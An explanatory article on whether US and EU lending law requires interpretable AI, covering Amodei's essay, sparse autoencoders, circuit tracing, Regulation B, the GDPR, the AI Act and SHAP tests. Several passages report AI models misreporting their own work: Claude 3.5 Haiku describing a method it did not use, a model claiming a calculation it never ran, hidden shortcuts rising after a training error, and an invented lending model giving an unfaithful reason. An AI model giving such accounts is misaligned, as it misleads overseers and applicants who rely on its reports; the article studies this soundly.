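# Interpretability as a requirement for AI in high-stakes and regulated decisions

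## What did Amodei claim about opacity and regulated decisions?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a system produces its outputs. It matters in practice where a wrong output could do serious harm, and where an organisation must explain its decision to someone. Lending is the usual example. A US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the principal reasons or say how to obtain them. A loan officer can read those reasons directly from a points-based scorecard, but the large neural networks behind current AI are far harder to read. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it.

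In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei called for much more interpretability research. Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in the subject as well as a scientific one. Most of the essay concerns the dangers of very capable AI, such as deception and misuse. Only three sentences discuss regulated decisions, and two later ones discuss a business plan. These sentences contain separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

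### Errors, mortgages and a business plan

Amodei's broadest claim was that AI systems are missing from many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because developers "can't fully set the limits on their behavior", and a few mistakes there could be very harmful. Testing shows only how a system behaved on the cases tried, so a developer who cannot see what produces the outputs has little basis for ruling out a rare, bad output on an untested case. Amodei expected interpretability to help put bounds on the possible errors. This is a claim about reliability, and it could be true even if no patient or borrower ever received an explanation. An organisation might also keep AI out because of cost or liability, so its absence from a field would not by itself show that opacity was the reason.

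Amodei wrote that for some applications, the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker to their adoption". His example was mortgage assessment, where he said the law requires decisions to be explainable. He named no statute or country and did not say what an explanation must contain. His argument combines a legal premise, that the lender must explain its decision, with a technical one, that nobody can explain what an opaque model decided. The legal bar follows only if "explain" means the same thing in both premises. Bounding the model's errors would not remove the bar, because a lender with a very reliable system could still owe the applicant reasons.

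Amodei described the business plan in a passage urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage over its rivals, especially in fields where being able to explain a decision is "at a premium". Competitors who disliked that prospect, he suggested, should invest more themselves. He named no product or date, and whether Anthropic has gained this advantage would have to be checked against the commercial record since then. The plan could work even if the mortgage claim is wrong, because customers might pay for better explanations that no law requires. But it would be worth less if lenders could already meet their legal duties with cheaper tools.

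### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units called neurons. Programmers write the procedure that trains the network, but not the rules the finished model uses to answer a question. Training gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the model's internal method emerges as a by-product. Amodei compared the process to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but does not choose the exact shape.

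Opacity here means that people don't understand why a model behaves as it does, even when nothing about it is secret. In a summary of its early research on small language models, Anthropic pointed out that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly and can record every neuron, yet do not know why the arithmetic results in the behaviour. A bank with full access to every number in its model would be in the same position.

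Reading neurons one at a time mostly fails in language models, though it had some success with image models, where researchers found neurons that respond to wheels or cars. Anthropic described a single language model neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls this polysemanticity. One hypothesised cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons.

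### Features, and how researchers find them

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that stands for a concept. Credit modellers often use the same word for an item of data about the applicant, such as income or card balances. Those items are input factors, which exist before the model runs.

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on recordings of the first one's activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They recorded the activity halfway through the model for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word. That activity is a list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

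$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern belonging to feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how strongly that pattern is present, *F* is the number of features and *b* is a fixed offset. Training minimises, on average over the recordings, the quantity

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the autoencoder has to rebuild the activity from a few features, it tends to learn recurring patterns, many of which match concepts a person would recognise. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several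 languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data was all text.

Amodei cited this work as having found over 30 million features. That figure reflects the capacity of the largest autoencoder, which was about 34 million features. Roughly 65% of those were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Amodei suspected that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so either count would be a small fraction of the total.

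Researchers choose a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" by looking at the text on which a feature is active, which does not show that the model uses the feature for anything. To test whether it does, they switch the feature off by setting it to zero at one place in the text, let the model finish its computation, and measure how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels", and compared the likelihood of "sad" with that of "happy". The two features that affected this comparison most stood for a wish to be alone and for sadness. Features for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone" were also among the most active but were less useful for understanding the prediction, so strong activity is a poor guide to influence.

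The test requires running the model again for every active feature at every position. Templeton and colleagues often used a faster approximation first to choose which features to test, and in their case studies its results correlated at 0.8 with those of the full test. They also ran the intervention in the opposite direction. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

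### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a group of features that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas triggers the feature for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together trigger the one for Austin.

The example comes from an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, really takes two steps or has memorised the answer. The method builds a more readable stand-in for the model and draws a diagram of which features influence which others on one prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists some feature labels from a diagram for almost the same sentence. One feature responds to Texas and Texan place names and makes words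 like "Texas" and "TX" more likely. Another responds to "capital" in the financial sense of loans and investment, which is irrelevant to the question.

In the Haiku diagram, Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route and a shortcut that ran in parallel. They then intervened in the real model, going further than switching features off by pushing them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account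 of the same research, takes this as evidence that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer. The diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including this one.

### A forecast, and an objection to mandates

In April 2025, based on results like these, Amodei set out a goal and a forecast. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He forecast that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, it would become a dependable way to diagnose faults in even very advanced models, which he called an "MRI for AI". Both the goal and the forecast concern problems with a model as a whole, including any tendency to deceive or seek power. Neither covers explaining to a borrower why an application failed, and a tool that does one of these tasks well could be of little use for the other.

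Amodei worried even then that AI might advance too fast for the research to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he went further and called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could catch up. The research has branched into different approaches. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work it could check against concrete safety tasks. Anthropic now also describes methods that translate a model's internal activity into readable text.

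In the 2025 essay Amodei opposed any law that would make developers run these diagnostic scans, "at least at this stage", because it was not clear what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. This is compatible with the mortgage passage, where a legal duty to explain decisions is a reason to value the research, because the two requirements are different. A lender must explain one decision to one applicant, and may do so by any adequate means, including using a simpler model. The mandate Amodei opposed would have required a developer to inspect a whole model with a technique that was still immature. His position is still awkward, because if the mortgage claim is correct, existing law already works as an interpretability requirement for any lender that wants to use a large network,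 and Anthropic planned to profit from meeting it.

Amodei's view of regulation has since changed, but the change concerns the safety of frontier models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed mandatory third-party testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments would have the power to block a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that essay's five principles for frontier safety, which range from risk assessments and audits to a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A borrower's right to reasons is a separate matter and rests on older law.

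### Three things called an explanation

Whether opacity is a legal bar depends on what counts as an explanation. People use the word for at least three things: the input factors that counted in the decision, the internal process that turned those factors into an output, and the justification for using those factors in that way.

Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom a clinician should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

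- **Factors.** Pregnancy counted most, followed by blood pressure, with the other findings contributing more weakly.
- **Process.** These findings activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and those features activated others for its further symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis.
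- **Justification.** The model went on to write that visual disturbances are a warning sign of severe preeclampsia. A doctor can check that against medical knowledge without knowing anything about the network.

In this case the written rationale matches what the researchers found inside the model, but that isn't always so. The same model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that roughly estimates the total and one that works out that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method justifies the answer, but the explanation is only plausible, not faithful, because it doesn't name what actually drove the output. Anthropic reports a worse case, in which a Claude model said it had run a calculation to find the cosine of a large number and the researchers could find no trace of any such calculation.

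Suppose a lender's network refuses a loan to a woman with high card balances. If the law requires only the factors behind the decision, the lender has to show that the balances actually affected it. The lender might do this by changing the inputs and watching the output, in which case the network's opacity would make the task harder but not impossible. If the law requires an explanation of the process, Amodei's claim is much stronger, and research on features and circuits is the natural place to look for that explanation. If the law requires a justification, the lender needs evidence that people with high balances repay less often and a lawful basis for acting on that evidence, and even a complete map of the network's circuits would provide neither.

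## What must a lender tell a person whom an automated system turns down?

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning. Requiring reasons was meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and easier for applicants to improve their credit or correct mistakes in their files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B, which covers mortgages and other loans.

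### What Regulation B requires

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice. If the notice offers to provide the reasons on request instead of stating them, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must be specific. It cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the passing score.

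The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which here means the input factors. A notice therefore breaks the rule if it names a plausible factor that played no part in the decision. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence", for example, without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

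Regulation B therefore requires the lender to state accurately which factors led to the refusal, but not to describe the system's internal process or justify the decision. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must list it in the notice, even if she cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. Amodei was right that a US mortgage lender must explain a refusal, but the explanation can be a list of two or three reasons.

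The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to disclose that it used the report, any credit score it used, and the key factors that lowered that score. These disclosures alone do not satisfy Regulation B. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed unpaid debts, its notice must give those debts as a reason. A lender that buys a score from another company must still work out its own reasons for the refusal.

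### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary requires a lender that uses a credit scoring system to take its reasons only from the factors the system scored, and to include every factor that was a principal reason. A lender that uses a judgmental system must give reasons that relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. Many lenders combine the two. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

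A scorecard produces a total, so the lender needs a way to pick out the factors that mattered most. One method in the commentary compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is the applicant's points on factor *j*, and *s̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, then

$$\text{shortfall}_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

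and the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Input factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Card balances | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Past delinquency | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 118 | 53 |

Card balances and length of credit history account for 40 of the 53 missing points, so the notice would list those two as the main reasons. Her delinquency record hardly counted against her because it is nearly as good as that of people who passed.

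Under the commentary, a lender may also compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose those averages were 34 for income, 22 for length of history, 24 for card balances and 33 for past delinquency. The shortfalls would then be 14, 12, 19 and 3. Card balances would still come first, but income would replace length of history as the second reason. A notice based on either comparison would comply. So even with a scorecard that anyone can read, the principal reasons depend partly on the comparison the lender chooses.

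Lenders may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these. This option allows for more complex models but is hard to apply to them. A scorecard gives each factor its own points, but in a neural network the effect of high card balances may depend on income and everything else in the application, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender first needs a reliable way to divide the result among the factors, and whether one exists is a technical question.

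### Where a language model fits

Suppose a lender gives the whole loan file to a language model and asks it to approve or refuse. The CFPB's definitions describe a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically, based on their key attributes. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", it must also meet four conditions:

- its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period
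- its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness
- they developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods
- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions weaken.

Any system that does not meet all four conditions is a judgmental one. A general-purpose language model fails at least the first two, because its developers trained it on general text for general use. It would therefore count as a judgmental system even if no human judgement is involved. This odd result arises because the conditions were written to determine which systems may use an applicant's age as a predictor, not to classify AI. A lender might move a language model into the scoring category by training it on the outcomes of past loans and validating it properly.

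The rule for judgmental systems fits such a model badly because it refers to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, and there may be no such person. A lender could argue instead that the model is an unvalidated kind of scoring system, since it evaluates applicants mechanically. Under either classification, the reasons must still describe the factors actually considered.

That requirement is harder to meet with a language model than with a scorecard, which has a fixed list of factors, because a model that reads the whole file could respond to anything in it, including the wording of an employer's letter. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but the answer would need checking, since Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers. If a loan officer makes the final decision after reading the model's summary, the notice must reflect what the officer reviewed,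 and the lender may also have to consider whether the model had in effect already decided.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, said that a lender still owes specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence, so it could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

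This is the closest US guidance has come to Amodei's "legal blocker", and it was conditional. The CFPB did not object to complexity itself, but it warned in a footnote that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB thought this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

A second CFPB circular, released in 2023 (Federal Register, 2024), dealt with vague or inexact reasons. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and the CFPB warned lenders not to simply tick the closest one. Applicants depend more on a precise notice when a model uses less obvious data. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, it would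 probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods, rather than just "purchasing history".

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it saw no good reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding guidance. The agency said much of its past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but it did not single out either circular. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

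The duty to give reasons remained because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, as does the warning against simply ticking the closest reason on a form. The circulars, by their own standard wording, imposed no legal requirements on lenders. A lender with an opaque model faces the same rule as before but less scrutiny from the CFPB, although state attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce the rule.

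A rule issued in April 2026 also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lending policy with discriminatory results could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend them. The law firm Cooley gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026 in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB's list of changes does not include the duty to give reasons. Two organisations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

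States can add duties of their own. Colorado's SB 26-189, for example, is due to take effect in January 2027.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

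The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was false.

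That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought she should also receive a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

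The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, and that the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used. In its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court added that she must also be able to understand how the data were used.

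The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation can show an applicant whether fixing the problems listed in a US notice would be enough to pass. Suppose the pass mark on the scorecard above is 115. If the applicant raised her points for card balances and length of history to the averages for people who just passed, her total would rise from 65 to 105, and she would still fail. The US notice would correctly list both reasons but leave out this shortfall.

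The court considered a full account of the steps unsuitable, and a counterfactual explanation describes how the output depends on the input without describing any steps in between. This makes it hard to argue, in defense of Amodei's claim, that the words "procedure and principles actually applied" require an account of what happens inside the model. The words "actually applied" still matter, as CK's case shows, because they rule out a neat explanation that does not match the real decision. The GDPR therefore probably requires more than Regulation B, since a bare factor name such as "length of residence" would not tell CK how the agency had used her data, but it requires far less than a circuit diagram.

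Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Austria could not exclude the right of access in advance whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The right also applies when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the case in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

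### Newer European rules for credit and high-risk AI

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so it can apply even when an employee takes part in the decision. The consumer has a right to human intervention, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and its logic and risks. The directive does not apply to loans secured by a mortgage, which is Amodei's example, so a European mortgage applicant has to rely on other law, such as the GDPR.

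The EU's AI Act adds a right that does cover mortgages. Its Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation. The organisation must clearly explain what part the system played and what the decision mainly rested on. As with the directive, the right still applies if a human was involved in the decision. A lender could explain both points without describing the network's internal steps.

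It is less clear when the right under Article 86 starts. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026). It is unclear whether that postponement includes Article 86.

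The structure of the Act suggests that the delay does not cover Article 86. According to the law firm Kennedys in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the European Commission's original proposal applied the delay to Chapter III, which contains the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes. If the final amendment follows the proposal on this point, the article itself has applied since August 2026.

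A lender could still argue that Article 86 does not apply to credit models before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed chapter. On this reading, no credit model is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The opposing argument is that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", so the list is enough to identify them. That reading gives Article 86 some effect from its own start date, but a lender cannot be sure that a court would adopt it.

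### When opacity is a legal bar

The federal and EU rules require accurate reasons that a person can understand. They do not require the lender to trace a decision through a model's features and circuits, and the CJEU considered a step-by-step account unsuitable for the person who receives it. The legal bar Amodei describes therefore applies only where a lender cannot establish which factors counted. A US mortgage lender whose network uses 40 known input factors can lawfully refuse an applicant if it can show which factors lowered her score most. If the lender instead uses a language model to process her whole file and nobody can establish what affected the output, it cannot send her an accurate notice, however well the model predicts repayment.

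## Can mechanistic interpretability supply the reasons the law asks for?

Lenders that use machine learning already have input attribution methods for finding the principal reasons for a refusal. These methods divide a model's output among its input factors by studying how the output responds to them, without explaining any of the model's internal steps. Mechanistic interpretability is worth the extra effort to a lender only if it reveals something these methods miss.

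### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP, a common method of this kind, borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input factors and the winnings are the model's prediction. Let *N* be the set of all *n* factors, and let *v(S)* be the model's average prediction when it knows only the applicant's factors in the set *S*. The share of factor *j* is

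$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

SHAP adds the applicant's factors one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when factor *j* is added, and averages that change over every possible order.

Suppose a model predicts a 4% chance of default for the average applicant and 16% for this applicant. Given only her card balances, the model would predict 9%, and given only her income, 6%. If the balances come first, they add 5 points and income adds 7. In the other order, income adds 2 and the balances add 10. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 7.5 points for balances and 4.5 for income and accounts for the full 12-point gap. It thus splits a neural network's prediction into something like the separate points of a scorecard, even though the effect of her balances depends on her income.

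As with the scorecard, the result depends on whom the lender compares her with. Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computation, because forty factors form about a trillion sets, so the software estimates them. An alternative method, LIME, takes sample cases, gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant, and fits a simple model to the network's predictions for them. It uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

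### FinRegLab's 2023 test

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, tested such tools with researchers at Stanford (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). They built four credit card models from US credit bureau records. The simplest was a logistic regression, the traditional statistical method, and the most complex was a neural network with hundreds of input factors. They chose 3,000 applicants who had more than a 10% chance of default according to one of the models, and treated them as refusals. Five companies and four open-source tools then had to identify the four factors that drove each refusal.

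Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. For each refused applicant they found another person who closely matched her on the four named factors. If those factors really drove the refusal, the model should refuse the look-alike too. In another test, they improved the four factors and counted how many applicants then passed. The averages for the complex models were:

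| | Raw SHAP | LIME | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Applicants accepted after the four factors improved (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |

"Raw" SHAP picks the factors that raised the predicted risk most. Some tools ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction, and these did worse on the look-alike test. Such a ranking can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, so a lender that relied on it could easily have sent inaccurate notices.

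Even the good tools often disagreed. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two raw SHAP tools had on average only 1.8 of their four factors in common. Some of the disagreement was over near-duplicates, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and grouping factors of the same type raised the overlap to about 2.3. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a shorter policy overview, recommends careful grouping for this reason. Naming one of several correlated factors as the sole driver probably leaves something out.

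Blattner and colleagues also asked the tools for changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, the tools proposed about 8 changes per person on average, and 80% of applicants then passed. For the large neural network, they proposed an average of 137 changes per person, and only 27% passed. Some of these applicants were far from the pass mark, which made the task harder. Still, a list of 137 changes is not concise, which is a problem for the kind of counterfactual explanation the CJEU suggested.

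The test did not include an actual notice. The data supplier had masked the names of some factors, so Blattner and colleagues could not check how well a lender would turn the drivers into reasons an applicant can read. They did show that a well-chosen tool can find relevant factors in a complex model without examining its internals.

Attribution tools reveal less about how factors combine. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. Existing tools cannot directly identify this interaction inside a complex model, though a circuit might show it. But Regulation B does not require a lender to say how a factor counted, so a notice listing both late payments and the mortgage balance would probably be enough.

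### Rating the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods that work without access to a model's internals. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as naming only the factors that mattered and giving similar explanations in similar cases. They weighted each property by how strongly, in their reading, each article of the EU AI Act requires it.

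SHAP scored highest for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, at 0.80 out of 1. This is the average of its scores for faithfulness (1.0), robustness (0.8) and brevity (0.6). Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. The property scores are Sovrano and colleagues' own judgments, based on published work, and are meaningful only relative to one another. They warn that a high total does not prove compliance. They gave SHAP full marks for faithfulness only in its exact form, but a lender with hundreds of factors has to use an approximation.

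Article 86 may matter less for credit than this ranking implies. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. But the directive excludes mortgages, so a mortgage lender would need to base that argument on the GDPR.

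### When a language model reads the file

SHAP divides a model's score among a fixed list of factors, but a language model that reads a whole mortgage file has no such list. An obvious shortcut is to ask the model for its reasons.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts in one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because these figures come from a training error, they do not predict how often a lending model would leave something out, but they suggest that a lender could make such omissions more common by training a model to write only acceptable-sounding reasons.

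Consider an invented case. A woman applies for a mortgage, and her file shows high card balances and a seven-month gap between two jobs. The model refuses the loan and writes that her card balances were the reason. The lender's analysts measure how strongly the model favours the answer "refuse" over "approve", then repeat the measurement after making one change at a time:

| Version | Score for "refuse" minus score for "approve" | Answer |
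|---|---|---|
| Original file | +2.0 | Refuse |
| Card balances reduced to zero | +1.8 | Refuse |
| Internal feature for gaps in employment switched off | −0.6 | Approve |
| Employment gap removed from the file | −0.9 | Approve |

The employment gap decided the result, and the balances barely affected it. The model's stated reason was therefore unfaithful, and a notice that repeated it would be inaccurate under Regulation B. The analysts need the scores as well as the answers, because a factor can count heavily against an applicant even if removing it alone would not reverse the refusal.

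Switching off the feature lets the lender check the model's own explanation, but it doesn't yet give the lender a reason to put in the notice. The notice must name something the model considered in the applicant's file, and the feature is a pattern inside the model, so someone still has to find the passages that activated it. The lender must also word the reason carefully. "Length of employment", one of the reasons on Regulation B's sample form, would mislead a woman who has worked for 15 years with one short break.

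### Would editing the file have been enough?

In this case, removing the gap from the applicant's file and running the model again reversed the refusal, just as switching off the feature did. Editing the file also tests the applicant's actual information, which is what the notice has to describe, and the lender can do it without seeing inside the model.

Looking inside the model could help the lender decide which parts of the applicant's file to edit. An analyst who has never thought about employment gaps will not test for them, but may notice an active feature labeled "employment gaps". The lender could get some of the same benefit by having software remove each part of the file in turn.

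The internal test has a clearer advantage when the same fact appears in several places. If the analysts delete the gap from the application form but leave it in the tax returns, the model may refuse the loan because the file contradicts itself. Switching off the feature avoids the contradiction but may put the model into a state that no real file would produce. Agreement between the two tests is better evidence than either result alone.

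Several weaknesses would make it risky to rely on the internal test by itself:

- **Coverage.** A sparse autoencoder captures only part of a model's activity, so a factor could influence the decision through the part it missed.
- **Labels.** The "employment gap" feature might respond mainly to maternity leave, which would raise a question of sex discrimination. It might also miss some gaps altogether. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that a feature can fail to respond to some examples of the concept it supposedly represents.
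- **Stability.** The same feature may have no influence on the next applicant's result, so the lender would have to repeat the analysis for every refusal. On most prompts, the circuit diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues drew gave no satisfying insight.
- **Access.** A lender that sends files to a vendor's model over the internet usually cannot read or change its internal activity. It can still edit the file.

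### What researchers in finance have tested

Researchers at two financial companies have published mechanistic studies with lending in mind. One study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024), came from the US lender Discover Financial Services and examined GPT-2 Small, a very small model that was already old. The researchers gave the model a description of a customer who says the company denied her a payment plan because she is on unemployment, and asked whether this was a fair-lending violation. On average, the model gave "Yes" about 2.3 times the probability of "No".

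They then looked for the parts of the model responsible for such answers. One prompt described a man with a credit score of 600 who qualified for $80,000, and a woman with the same income and a score of 800 who qualified for only $40,000. The model favoured "Yes" when asked whether this was a gender-based violation. In a matching prompt both applicants were men, and the model favoured "No". The researchers copied internal activity from the first run into the second, one part at a time, to see which parts moved the answer towards "Yes". This technique, called activation patching, identified a few of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

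One of those heads, 10.7, illustrates the stability problem. It strongly favoured "Yes" in the patching experiment, but in an earlier analysis, which used the unemployment prompts and a different method, it was among the heads that most favoured "No". A bank could not assume from either result that this head always has the same effect.

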